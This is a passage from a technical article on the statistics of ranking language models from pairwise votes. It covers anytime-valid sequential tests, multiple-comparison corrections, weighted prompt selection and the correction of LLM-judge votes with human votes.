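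Another solution is to estimate the best stake from earlier votes, as Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues do. They run two gamblers, one betting on each model, and stop when either reaches 20. If the models might be exactly equal, both gamblers could produce a false alarm, and the threshold has to rise to 40. With the ideal stake, a 10-point lead takes about 8,900 votes to reach it. (Their full method also chooses the prompts.)

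#### Intervals that allow repeated checking

The same bets can test any win rate, not only 50%. The win rates not yet rejected form an interval called a confidence sequence. With 95% probability, the interval contains the true win rate at every check.

These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. In a standard construction tuned to work best at 9,500 votes, the margin of error is 3.0 standard errors at that count, 3.8 at 1,000 votes and 3.3 at 100,000. An ordinary interval uses 1.96 throughout. Even where it works best, this construction requires about 2.4 times as many votes as an ordinary interval to reach the same precision.

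With the wider interval, the evaluator can safely stop when a lead looks convincing, but the estimated lead at that moment still tends to be too large. The evaluator should therefore report the interval along with the estimate.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues warn in *CELEUS* that ordinary intervals can also fail when an evaluator keeps updating them and stops once they are narrow enough. They built anytime-valid intervals for a single model's score and reached the target precision with 54% to 62% fewer test samples than other methods. Most of that reduction comes from choosing the samples and predicting the missing results. When votes compare two close models, stopping at a chosen width is fairly safe even with ordinary intervals, because the width depends almost entirely on the number of votes rather than on which model is winning.

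### Testing many pairs at once

Comparing many models creates extra chances for error, just as checking many times does. The interval around one model's score does not measure the chance that some other model is better. *The Leaderboard Lottery* describes simulations that redrew the test questions, using data modeled on a public benchmark leaderboard. The reported winner was truly the best model in only 0% to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Groups large enough to include the best model 95% of the time contained 8 to 35 models.

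*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, applies e-processes to this problem. Its method, SERPANT, keeps one e-process for each direction of each pair, so ten models have 90. To limit the chance of any false claim to 5%, SERPANT uses a Bonferroni correction, which means an e-process must reach 90/0.05 = 1,800, rather than the 20 required for a single e-process, before SERPANT declares one model better than another. If it finds that A is better than B and B is better than C, it then also places A above C.

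The correction requires fewer extra votes than the threshold suggests, because wealth grows exponentially with the number of votes. With the ideal stake and a 10-point lead, wealth reaches 20 after about 7,200 votes and 1,800 after about 18,100. For all 427 models on Arena, the threshold would be 3.6 million, which would take about 36,500 votes on the pair to reach.

SERPANT chooses the battles in a kind of tournament, using earlier results to concentrate votes on the models that are hardest and most important to separate. Choosing battles this way would undermine ordinary confidence intervals, but the e-processes remain valid because each gambler bets only when the relevant pair meets, and SERPANT chooses the pair before the vote.

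A less strict correction called e-Holm slightly reduces the number of votes needed. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to rank models on fixed sets of test questions. The threshold is 20 plus the shortfall of every gambler who has less than 20. In every pair, the gambler who backs the weaker model ends up with almost nothing. Ten models make 45 pairs, and the shortfalls of those 45 gamblers alone keep the threshold at about 920, so e-Holm can save at most about 1,600 of the 18,100 votes.

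Gao and colleagues also adapted SERPANT to fixed benchmarks. They found that its guarantee of limiting false claims held when the questions behaved like independent draws from one population, but that it made too many false claims when models had different strengths on different questions or when results within a conversation depended on one another.

Human voting could break the guarantee in similar ways. Suppose A is better at writing code and B at writing letters, and they are equal overall. If each prompt comes at random from the same mix, A has a 50% chance of winning every vote and the guarantee holds. But if many programmers visit the site on the same afternoon, the gambler backing A gets a run of favorable bets and may reach the threshold. One visitor who casts 20 votes with the same strong preference could have the same effect. A private evaluation can avoid both problems by shuffling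 the prompts and limiting the votes per rater, but a public site has less control over its prompts and voters.

### Rank confidence sequences

Khosravi and Huo's rank confidence sequences are another way to correct for many comparisons. The method tests complete orderings of the models, starting with every possible ordering (13 for three models, if ties are allowed).

1. After each test question, the method updates a gambler for each direction of each pair, who bets that one model will outscore the other.
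2. For each ordering, it averages the wealth of the gamblers whose bets would be bad ones if that ordering were true. If the ordering is A, B, C, those are the gamblers who back B over A, C over A and C over B.
3. If the average reaches 20, it discards the ordering for good.
4. It reports only what all the remaining orderings have in common. If A is above C in every one of them, it reports that A is better than C.

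The method can make a false statement only after it discards the one true ordering. The chance of that is at most 5%, so a threshold of 20 is enough however many orderings there are. In the simulation with six equal models and 200 looks at the data, the method made a false statement in 1.6% of runs. In a simulation with 13 true differences, it found an average of 12.79 by the end, nearly as many as the 12.98 found by standard methods with a single look.

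The method suits benchmarks because every model answers the same questions. A hard question lowers all the scores, and comparing two models question by question removes much of that shared variation. Identifying the top three of six models took 16% of the full evaluation when the models' results were strongly correlated, compared with 41% when they were independent.

Battles lack this structure because each vote compares only two models, usually on a prompt that no other pair has answered. They also yield only a win rate for each pair, not a separate score for each model. If preferences form a cycle, none of the 13 orderings is true and the proof fails. The evaluator could assume there are no cycles, but the error rate would then depend on that assumption. The method also requires a fixed list of models and a question order that doesn't depend on earlier results, so it would have to start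 again whenever a public leaderboard added a model.

#### Asking a narrower question

An evaluation can stop sooner when there is less to determine. A developer may want to know only whether its new model is among the top five, not which other models are. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, designed tests for this and for finding the whole top group. They compared 15 models at a time on six benchmarks. Their method used 41% to 47% fewer questions than rank confidence sequences to identify the top five, and 35% to 54% fewer to determine whether one chosen model was among them.

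Asking the direct question also avoids the extra data needed to settle a near-tie between fifth and sixth place. The question can still be answered quickly for a model that is clearly first or clearly tenth. These savings were found using benchmark scores, but the same logic applies to votes.

### When Arena lists a model

Arena's published rule for listing a model requires at least 1,000 votes and also requires the model's rating to "stabilize". The rule doesn't define "stabilize", so outsiders can't check whether Arena applies it the same way to every model.

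A stable score can still be inaccurate. A score based on 1,000 votes typically moves by only about three points over the next 100 votes, because the old votes outnumber the new ones ten to one, but its margin of error is still about ±22 points. A graph of the score would look settled long before the score was precise enough to place the model among the leaders.

A better rule would be to stop once the margin of error reaches a chosen size. Reaching ±10 points takes about 4,600 votes, close to the number received by each of the newest models in the November top ten. Because the margin of error hardly depends on which model is winning, this rule would favor neither lucky nor unlucky models.

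The vague wording probably does little harm to public models, because listing a model doesn't end the voting and later votes correct the score. Arena also says that it can't pause or end the test of a public model once it has begun, so a developer can't stop it at a flattering moment. (Developers can withdraw unreleased models, which is a separate problem.)

Checking the leaderboard every week is a bigger source of error, because Arena uses ordinary confidence intervals. Suppose someone could compare a model's interval with its true score after every 1,000 votes, up to the 84,000 that Claude Opus 4.6 has now. Even if nothing about the voters or prompts changed, there would be about a 36% chance that the interval missed the true score at least once.

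This matters most for news about narrow leads. Gemini 4 Argon's November lead over Muse Wonder is about 2.0 standard errors, which barely passed the usual test. For a reader who has been waiting for the two models to separate, the bar should be at least 3.0. Carbon's 20-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is about 3.4 standard errors and would pass for most vote counts.

### Stopping because two models are practically equal

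Tests that look only for a winner have no good way to end when the models are tied. If two models are exactly equal, the gambler's wealth will probably never reach the threshold, and Kuang and Xia note that their method may also run forever. An evaluator could cap the number of votes, but reaching the cap shows only that the test found no winner. Wald's test does end, but reaching its lower limit indicates only that A doesn't lead by 10 points, and B could be better.

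The evaluator can use two more gamblers to show that the models are practically equal. If gaps below 10 points don't matter, one gambler bets against the claim that A leads by 10 points or more, and the other bets against the claim that B does. When both have reached 20, the evaluator stops and reports that the gap is smaller than 10 points. Neither threshold needs a correction for running two tests, because at most one of the claims can be true, and the report is false only if the gambler betting against that true claim reaches 20.

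If the models are equal, this takes about 11,000 decisive votes on average. With a margin of 3 points, it takes about 120,000. The number of votes needed also rises steeply as the true gap approaches the margin. If A leads by 9 points, showing that the lead is below 10 takes about 700,000 votes. An evaluator would then do better to report the estimated gap and stop.

The evaluator can run these two gamblers alongside the two who look for a winner and stop at whichever conclusion comes first. The conclusions are compatible, so with enough votes the evaluator could establish both that A is ahead and that its lead is less than 10 points.

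A margin can also work in the opposite direction, by requiring a lead to be large enough to matter. Gao and colleagues ranked ten open models on a set of school mathematics problems and found that Granite-4.1-8B was better than Phi-4 by 0.7 percentage points. When they required a lead of more than one point, their method no longer ranked either model above the other. The margin kept a difference too small to matter from deciding the order, but it didn't prove that the models were equal.

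The evaluator has to base the margin on the decision at hand and set it before seeing the votes. A company that would pay 20% more only for a model that wins at least 53% of decisive votes can use a margin of about 21 rating points. If two models are equal, the company would need about 2,500 votes on average to show that they are within this margin, and it could then buy the cheaper one.

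## Choosing which prompts raters see

After picking two models to compare, an evaluator must choose which prompts to show raters. Some prompts separate the models within a few votes, while others produce answers so similar that raters choose almost at random. Showing more of the prompts that separate the models can save votes, but it can also change which model wins unless the evaluator corrects for the uneven sampling.

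### How much prompts differ

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues grouped Arena's prompts by topic and took 30 from each of several topics. They had a language model judge GPT-4's answers against those of Llama-2-70b, a weaker open model. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on one programming topic but 53% on film recommendations.

If human raters had the same preferences, six votes would usually be enough to show that GPT-4 is better on the programming prompts. It would win all six 83% of the time, while two equal models would produce six straight wins for either side only 3% of the time. On film recommendations, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 2,200 votes. (The 53% is a rough figure, because 30 prompts give a standard error of about nine percentage points.)

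### Putting the most different answers first

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, tried to find the useful prompts before any rater saw them. Their method has three steps:

1. Both models answer every prompt on a list.
2. For each prompt, the method compares the probabilities that the two models gave to the successive words of their own answers. It measures the difference by Kullback-Leibler divergence or by cross-entropy, a closely related quantity.
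3. Raters work through the list, starting with the prompt that has the largest difference.

The list had 100 prompts from each of five datasets. The table shows how the number of ties in the first 20% of the list changed compared with a random order.

| Models compared | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, two sizes | −55% | −51% |
| Dolly, two sizes | −22% | −7% |
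| Flan-T5 against Dolly | +1% | −10% |

The method worked best for comparing two sizes of the same model, which is encouraging for a company that wants to compare successive versions of its own model. It helped little in comparing models from different families, which tied less often even without it.

Reducing ties by a given percentage reduces the votes needed by a smaller percentage. About 24% of the leading models' battles on Arena end in ties. A 55% cut would lower that to 11%, and the evaluator would then get the same number of decisive votes from about 15% fewer battles. The method also requires both answers in advance, along with word-by-word probabilities that many companies don't release.

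### When harder prompts change the winner

Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge that their ordering may over-represent some challenges and under-represent prompts on which the models behave alike. This kind of bias can reverse which model comes out ahead in a comparison.

Suppose a company's staff use a model for two prompts, asking for a letter 80% of the time and for code 20% of the time. Raters prefer model A's letter to model B's 45% of the time, and A's code to B's 65% of the time. A's win rate in actual use is 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 65% = 49%, so B is slightly better for this company. But the evaluator thinks code separates the models better, and collects 500 votes on each prompt.

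| Prompt | Share of use | Votes | Wins for A | Weight | Weighted wins for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 80% | 500 | 225 | 1.6 | 360 |
| Code | 20% | 500 | 325 | 0.4 | 130 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | 550 | | 490 |

A simple count gives A 55% of the votes, a lead of 35 Arena points. That share is more than three standard errors above 50%, so the evaluator would confidently pick the wrong model. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would shrink the standard error without correcting the mistake.

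Inverse-probability weighting fixes this. It weights each vote by its prompt type's share of the company's real prompts (the target distribution), divided by that type's share of the votes. Letters get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and code gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted count is 490 out of 1,000, which matches the true 49%.

Weights can correct the bias from a badly chosen mix of prompts, but the evaluator then needs more votes for the same precision. With 500 votes on each prompt, the evaluator needs about 38% more votes to match a sample with 80% letters and 20% code. An evaluator who stops partway down a fixed list like that of Boubdir and colleagues can't apply the correction, because the remaining prompts had no chance of selection.

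### Betting on decisive prompts

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues build this weighting into a sequential test. As in their test described earlier, two imaginary gamblers bet on the two models, and voting stops when either gambler's wealth reaches 20. Each vote goes as follows:

1. A language model reads the prompts that remain, along with ten earlier prompts and their winners. It predicts how likely raters are to prefer each model on the prompts that look most decisive.
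2. The method works out which prompts would help each gambler most. The one backing A gains from prompts that A will probably win, and the one backing B from prompts that B will probably win.
3. It mixes the two sets of sampling probabilities in proportion to the gamblers' current wealth, starting from an even mix. It also keeps a small probability for every other prompt.
4. It draws a prompt, both models answer, and a rater votes.
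5. It updates each gambler's wealth for the win or loss, then multiplies it by the prompt's weight.

For the gambler backing A, the best sampling probability of a prompt is proportional to

target share × (ν / (1 − ν))^π.

Here π is the predicted probability that raters prefer A on that prompt, and ν is the leading model's estimated win rate over the whole target. The gambler backing B uses the same formula with the fraction inverted.

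Suppose two prompts are equally important, and raters prefer A 90% of the time on the first and 60% on the second. A's overall win rate is 75%, so ν/(1 − ν) is 3. The gambler backing A would draw the first prompt with probability 3^0.9 / (3^0.9 + 3^0.6), or 58%, instead of 50%. At a 75% win rate, the best stake is half the gambler's wealth, so a win multiplies it by 1.5 before weighting. After weighting, a win on the first prompt multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.50/0.58 = 1.29, and a win on the second by 1.5 × 0.50/0.42 = 1.79.

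The weights keep the bets fair, so if A has no overall lead, the expected wealth of the gambler backing A can't rise, whichever prompts the method selects most often. Poor predictions therefore can't push the error rate above the 5% limit, though they can waste votes.

#### How much prompt choice can save

In the two-prompt example, the test takes roughly 21 votes instead of 23, a saving of about 9%. When two models are nearly equal, the formulas of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues imply that perfect predictions would divide the number of votes by about

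1 + 4v,

where v is the variance, across prompts, of the probability that raters prefer A. The quantity 4v is the share of the variation in votes that comes from differences between prompts. The rest comes from raters who disagree about the same prompt, and choosing prompts can't remove it.

| Standard deviation of A's win rate across prompts | Votes saved with perfect predictions |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 4% |
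| 20 percentage points | 14% |
| 30 percentage points | 26% |

With this stake, the method could reduce the number of votes by at most half, even if every prompt had a unanimous winner. In a simulation with 10,000 invented prompts, it used about 27% fewer votes than random selection.

Real predictions contain errors, which reduce the saving. In theory, prompt choice still helps for close models as long as the errors vary less from prompt to prompt than the true probabilities do. This means the language model has to do better than predicting the same probability for every prompt.

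#### Results on recorded votes

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues replayed three datasets. The first had 140,000 Arena votes, and the second, PPE, had 16,000 Arena votes on prompts in many languages. The third, UltraFeedback, had 63,000 comparisons based on GPT-4's ratings. The table shows how often each way of choosing prompts needed fewer votes than uniform sampling, which gives every prompt the same chance.

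| Prompts favored | Arena | PPE | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely decisive, predicted by a language model | 57% | 57% | 59% |
| Most uncertain, predicted by a simpler statistical model | 12% | 38% | 17% |
| Most uncertain, predicted by the same language model | 35% | 41% | 68% |
| Least overlap in wording between the two answers | 43% | 44% | 41% |

The advantage in the first row is small. On the main Arena dataset, 57% is about one standard error above 50%, so it could easily be due to chance. The last row is also evidence against the idea that a prompt is useful when the models' answers differ, though overlap in wording is a cruder measure of difference than the one Boubdir and colleagues used.

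Choosing the most uncertain prompts usually did worse than uniform sampling. When raters split evenly on a prompt, both gamblers tend to lose money. With a stake of half their wealth, a win followed by a loss leaves a gambler with 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of what they had. This does not conflict with the earlier finding that even pairs of models are the most informative, because that finding was about measuring the gap between two scores precisely. Uncertain prompts can similarly help an evaluator who wants a precise win rate, but this test only has to find out which model is ahead. The 68% for UltraFeedback shows that the rule can still beat uniform sampling on some data, although it picked the right model slightly less often there (95.4% of the time instead of 97.5%).

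The 5% guarantee may also not cover the whole list of prompts in these experiments. The language model shortlisted ten prompts for each vote, and all the others apparently shared a probability of 0.1%. On a list of 200 prompts, a shortlisted prompt would then have a weight of about 0.05, and both gamblers would lose at least 90% of their wealth on a typical vote. Since the tests did finish, either the sampling was more even than this or the weights were calculated only within the shortlist, in which case the guarantee wouldn't cover the whole list.

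### How much of the saving comes from sorting

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues rank many models by running this test inside a sorting algorithm. They use the adaptive error tolerance described earlier, which allows a larger chance of error on close pairs. They set each pair's tolerance from twenty trial votes, which give rough estimates of the gap between the two models and of how fast evidence will accumulate.

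The full version with quicksort used 9.7% of the available votes on the Arena data, 21.8% on PPE and 6.8% on UltraFeedback. The table breaks these figures down. Its first row is estimated from the average number of pairs that quicksort compares, and the other rows are measured.

| Version of quicksort | Arena | PPE | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses every vote on each pair it compares | 22% | 39% | 41% |
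| Stops early, with random prompts and a 5% tolerance | 15.6% | 28.4% | 14.5% |
| Adds prompt choice | 15.0% | 29.7% | 11.5% |
| Adds adaptive tolerance, with random prompts | 13.4% | 27.1% | 11.9% |
| Adds prompt choice and a higher tolerance, the same for all pairs | 11.1% | 22.3% | 11.9% |
| Adds prompt choice and adaptive tolerance | 9.7% | 21.8% | 6.8% |

Most of the reduction comes from skipping pairs and stopping early. At a 5% tolerance, prompt choice reduced votes by 4% on the Arena data and 21% on UltraFeedback, but increased them by 5% on PPE. It helped more when combined with adaptive tolerance, reducing votes by 28%, 43% and 20% respectively. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest this is because a high tolerance makes tests short, and the predictions are good at finding a few decisive prompts.

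On both sets of Arena votes, accepting more errors on every pair worked nearly as well as adapting the tolerance to each pair. The experiments allowed a tolerance as high as 99%, where a gambler needs to reach only 1/0.99 ≈ 1.01, so a single vote can decide the order.

The resulting rankings agreed with recorded preferences almost as often as a Bradley-Terry fit to all the votes did. Agreement was 61.0% on the Arena data, compared with 62.6% for the full fit, 59.3% compared with 59.8% on PPE, and 74.7% compared with 75.0% on UltraFeedback. A random order would agree 50% of the time, so the Arena ranking kept about 87% of the full fit's improvement over chance.

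High agreement doesn't mean that the method can separate close models, because swapping two of them in the ranking hardly changes the agreement. On both sets of Arena votes, the method used only about 40 votes per compared pair. At the usual error rates, 40 votes can reliably detect a win rate of at least about 72%, or a rating gap of 165 points. In a separate check on ten PPE models, even all the recorded votes gave a significant winner for only 22 of the 45 pairs. The method ordered ten pairs wrongly, nine of which had no significant winner.

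Results from SERPANT, the method described earlier that ranks two models only when the evidence supports it, show the same thing. With the same number of votes, it settled none of the pairs in the Arena data, 0.6% in PPE and 37% in UltraFeedback. Spreading votes over all unsettled pairs slows it down, but it doesn't have to rank the pairs it hasn't settled.

Running the language model to choose prompts cost between 2 and 10 cents for each human vote saved, and a smaller open model, Gemma 4 26B, worked nearly as well as Gemini 3.6 Flash. The evaluator only needs to check that the total number of votes falls.

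### When uniform sampling does better

Research on fixed benchmarks gives mixed evidence about adaptive prompt choice. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) use earlier models' results to choose which questions to ask a new model when estimating its accuracy. On two groups of benchmarks, their method matched the precision of uniform sampling while asking as few as one fifth as many questions.

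In July 2026, Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied the same task with intervals that remain valid after every question. In simulations, no way of choosing questions was best throughout, and uniform sampling sometimes beat the adaptive rules. They identify two causes:

- **Poor predictions.** Earlier models' results may be a bad guide to a new model that differs from them, and learning its strengths takes extra questions.
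- **Very uneven sampling.** A question with a tiny sampling probability gets a huge weight when it does come up. The gambler has to keep every bet small to survive that event, which slows the growth of wealth on all the other questions.

The second problem can be severe. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and one of them has a hundredth of its normal chance of selection. In a test of whether the model's accuracy is 50%, the largest safe bet falls to about one sixty-seventh of its size under uniform sampling. In one set of simulations, an adaptive rule did much worse than uniform sampling even though it was given the true probability of a correct answer to every question.

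Neither study used human votes on pairs of models. Human preferences are probably harder to predict than benchmark results, because many earlier models have answered the same benchmark questions, while a new pair of models has no such record. The large saving that Wu and colleagues found is therefore unlikely to carry over in full. An evaluator could start with mostly uniform sampling and shift towards the prompts chosen using predictions only if early votes match those predictions. Giving every prompt at least half its normal chance of selection would limit any weight to two.

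### Expert prompts and category leaderboards

An evaluator can also choose to measure performance only on hard prompts. For example, a software company may care only about difficult coding requests, so it can use the win rate on those requests without correction.

Arena offers several leaderboards of this kind. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes an early one. LMSYS judged prompts by seven criteria, including whether they require a specific output, knowledge of a field or several levels of reasoning. Arena now also has leaderboards for particular occupations, and one called Arena Expert for prompts written by expert contributors. LMArena has called this leaderboard "a great way to differentiate between frontier models".

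Expert prompts may well widen the gaps between models' scores, but a category has fewer votes. According to LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories*, a category leaderboard applies the main leaderboard's ranking method to only the conversations in that category. If a tenth of the votes qualify, the margins of error become about 3.2 times as wide. A model with Gemini 4 Carbon's 4,255 votes would have about 425 in the category, and its margin would grow from ±10 to ±33 points. The gaps between models would have to more than triple before the category leaderboard could separate them better than the full one.

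The trade-off is much better for an evaluator who can collect new votes on expert prompts alone. If those prompts double the gap between two close models, the evaluator needs only a quarter as many votes to confirm it. But the result applies to expert use. On Arena, it also reflects the preferences of a different group of raters, because visitors vote on their own prompts.

### Rankings that change with the prompt

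*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* replaces the single score per model with one that depends on the prompt. A model's score on a prompt is its base score plus its adjustment for each of the prompt's tags. There are ten possible tags, such as "code", "creativity" and "math". The study fitted these scores to the 140,000 Arena votes for ten models, leaving out ties, and calculated a 95% range for each model's rank.

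Some models' ranks changed greatly with the type of prompt. Grok-4 ranked last on complex coding prompts and first on creative ones, and in both cases its range contained only that rank. Qwen-Max ranked second on complex coding, with a range of 1 to 3, and ninth on creative prompts, with a range of 4 to 10. ChatGPT-4o was more consistent and ranked between first and fourth on every tag. Changing the proportions of coding and creative prompts in a leaderboard can therefore move Grok-4 or Qwen-Max up or down.

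Many of the other differences are uncertain. On problem-solving prompts, eight of the ten models had rank ranges that included first place. Each range has a 5% chance of error, so about five of the 100 ranges (ten models on ten tags) could be wrong. The results for complex coding also depend on the assumption that the adjustments for different tags can be added together. Grok-4 ranked fifth on prompts with only the "code" tag but last when the calculation combined six tags. If tags interact, for example because a model handles complexity well in code but not elsewhere, adding the adjustments may be misleading.

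A second analysis used about 55,000 votes to rank five older models at different prompt lengths. GPT-4-1106 was clearly first on prompts shorter than about 240 tokens (words or parts of words). On prompts longer than 1,127 tokens, any of the five models could have held any rank. These votes give a buyer with long documents no reason to prefer one model over another, so price or speed would be a better basis for choosing.

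A public site can't choose its visitors' prompts, but it can choose which models answer each one. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, propose a method that, for each prompt, favors the pairs of models whose comparison on that kind of prompt is most uncertain. The goal is to learn which model is best for each kind of prompt, so that a service can send coding requests to one model and poetry requests to another.

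In simulations with three or five models and 1,000 votes, this method often led to much better recommendations than choosing pairs uniformly. Several other adaptive rules, including Double Thompson Sampling, sometimes did worse than uniform choice. The simulated models' performance often varied widely between kinds of prompt. If the performance of today's leading models varies less, as it may, the method would need many more votes to find a specialist. Raters would also compare some pairs mostly on code and others mostly on creative writing, which would distort an overall ranking based on unweighted votes. A site using the method would therefore have to record the sampling probabilities so it could weight the votes.

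## Using model judges to save human votes

A language model can act as a judge, picking the better of two answers for a small fraction of the price of a human vote. Model judges disagree with people too often to replace them, but an evaluator can use a small set of human votes to correct a large set of judge votes. On recorded Arena votes, this correction cut the number of human votes needed for a given precision by about 8% to 25%, depending on the judge.

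### Correcting the judge

Suppose a judge votes on 20,000 battles between models A and B and picks A in 58% of them. People vote on a random 1,000 of the same battles and pick A in 51%, while the judge picks A in 57% of those 1,000. The judge therefore seems to overstate A's win rate by 6 percentage points, and the corrected figure is 58% − 6% = 52%. This is the prediction-powered estimate:

estimate = judge's average over all battles + average of (human vote − judge vote) over the sample.

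A vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0. Any bias in the judge raises one term and lowers the other by the same amount on average, so the bias cancels out however large it is. The evaluator only has to choose at random which battles people see.

The estimate can still be noisy. Suppose that people and the judge each pick A half the time and agree on 75% of battles. The difference between their votes is 0 in those battles and +1 or −1 in the rest, so its variance is 0.25. Human votes alone have the same variance, so using the judge saves no human votes. With lower agreement, the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge.

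The remedy is to give the judge's votes a weight, λ, in both terms:

estimate = λ × judge's average over all battles + average of (human vote − λ × judge vote) over the sample.

The bias still cancels, and the evaluator can choose λ to minimize the noise. If the judge votes on far more battles than people do, nearly all the noise comes from the second term. Write H for a human vote and J for a judge vote. The variance per human vote is

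Var(H) − 2λ Cov(H, J) + λ² Var(J),

which is smallest when λ = Cov(H, J) / Var(J). Substituting this value leaves

(1 − ρ²) × Var(H),

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge votes. The evaluator therefore needs a fraction ρ² fewer human votes for the same precision. For balanced votes, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one, so 75% agreement gives a correlation of 0.5 and saves a quarter of the human votes.

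| Agreement | Correlation | Change in human votes with the best weight | Change with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.32 | −10% | +36% |
| 75% | 0.50 | −25% | none |
| 80% | 0.60 | −36% | −20% |
| 90% | 0.80 | −64% | −60% |

If the judge agrees with 75% of human votes, the number of decisive votes needed for a 10-point gap falls from 9,500 to about 7,100. Disagreement among people limits the savings. If two raters agree on 80% of battles, even a judge that predicted exactly what share of people would prefer each answer could save at most 60% of the votes.

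### How much judges have saved

*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) tested the weighted estimate on about 33,000 Arena votes covering 20 early models. With GPT-4 as the judge, the estimate saved an average of 12.2% of the human votes on a pair. Skywork-8B, a much smaller judge, saved 8.3% as released and 24.8% after further training on human votes. The training data excluded the model being evaluated, so an evaluator with old votes could expect a similar benefit for a new model. The trained judge saved less on MT-Bench (12.6%).

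Zhou, Song and Zanette found that GPT-4's uncorrected win rates were heavily biased, and collecting more judge votes wouldn't have fixed the bias. The saving in human votes depends only on the correlation between the judge's votes and human votes, so an evaluator can predict it from a small pilot.

Recent model judges do not clearly agree with people more often than older ones do. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected votes on data-analysis reports by 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Users supplied the data and picked the better of two anonymous reports. Three recent judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, agreed with the users on 66% to 67% of 500 comparisons. If the votes were balanced, using judges with this level of agreement would save only 10% to 12% of the human votes.

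Judges may agree with people even less often on the closest pairs. Sun and colleagues included many mismatched pairs, and their top model led the second by 133 points. The 2026 paper *From Feelings to Metrics* measured how often judges agree with each other, rather than with people. Agreement averaged 78% and was lowest for two similar models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B.

Judges also value different things. In the data-analysis comparisons, people chose the report with more figures 70% of the time and the judges 57%, while the judges more often chose the report that had involved more tool use. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. They picked the more correct one 68% to 78% of the time, and people did so 41% of the time. (The judges decided which report was more correct, so this doesn't prove that people chose worse analyses.)

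These differences changed the ranking. The judges' rankings had a correlation of only 0.46 to 0.64 with the human ranking. Some of the mismatch is due to chance, because each model had only about 80 battles in the sample.

Some studies report that model judges beat people at predicting contested votes. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that such results can come from comparing judges and people against different baselines. With matched baselines, people did better overall on all three of its benchmarks.

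### Judges that favor their own family

Judges tend to prefer answers from their own model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge favored its own model's answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Neither the quality of the answers nor knowledge of which model wrote them explained the effect.

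The preference can extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that found a bias towards the judge's own model family even after adjusting for answer quality, and another study in which judges favored models that behaved like them. The adjustment matters because a company that makes a good judge may also make other good models, which the judge would be right to rank highly.

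The corrected estimate removes this bias if people vote on a random sample of the pair's battles. The bias is harder to remove for a new model with no human votes. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates such a model's score by learning from older models how each judge departs from human preferences. On Arena data, this method had smaller errors than the alternatives tested. But it assumes that each judge's bias depends on measurable features of the answers, such as length and formatting, and that this relationship also holds for the new model. The assumption fails if a judge favors its own model family in ways those features don't capture. More judge votes also can't remove the uncertainty in the older models' human scores.

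### Rank sets from human and judge votes

Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, were the first to use this correction to give each model a rank set, a range of possible places like Arena's rank spread. Their method, presented at the NeurIPS conference, works in three steps:

1. It makes a prediction-powered estimate of every model's average win rate against the others.
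2. It draws a region around these estimates that contains all the true win rates together with a chosen probability, such as 95%.
3. It ranks one model above another only if the first has the higher win rate everywhere in the region. The number of models ranked above and below a model then gives its range of places.

Chatzi and colleagues started with 14,947 Arena comparisons among 12 models and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus judge each one. They then built rank sets 1,000 times, each time from 6,336 randomly chosen comparisons. They used the human votes on all 6,336 as a benchmark.

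With GPT-4's votes alone, the most likely rank differed from the benchmark for seven of the 12 models, including the top two. Adding 990 human votes, only 15 per pair, reduced that number to three. The rank sets from GPT-4's votes alone were also narrower, which made them look more certain, but they were wrong more often. Adding GPT-4 or Claude 3 votes to the 990 human votes gave a better balance of narrowness and accuracy than human votes alone, but adding GPT-3.5 votes did not.

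This method assumes that the evaluator doesn't use earlier votes to choose later battles. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* removes that assumption with inverse-probability weighting, and gives the judge a separate weight for each pair. In simulations with ten models, this approach reduced the mean squared error of the scores by 30% to 36% compared with human votes alone, which is equivalent to reaching the same accuracy with about a third fewer human votes.

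The judge also made it easier to identify the best model. After 10,000 votes, uniform sampling could prove which model was best in 38% of runs, compared with 52% when pairs were chosen adaptively and 74% when the judge was added as well. However, the votes came from a reward model, which scores answers automatically, instead of from people. A reward model always gives the same answer the same score, so a judge can probably predict its votes better than human votes, and the savings with human votes are likely to be smaller.

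### Deciding when to buy a human vote

An evaluator who pays for both kinds of vote has to decide how many battles to send to people. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share when the judge votes on every battle and people vote on a random fraction p:

p = √( (cost of a judge vote / cost of a human vote) × E / (V − E) ).

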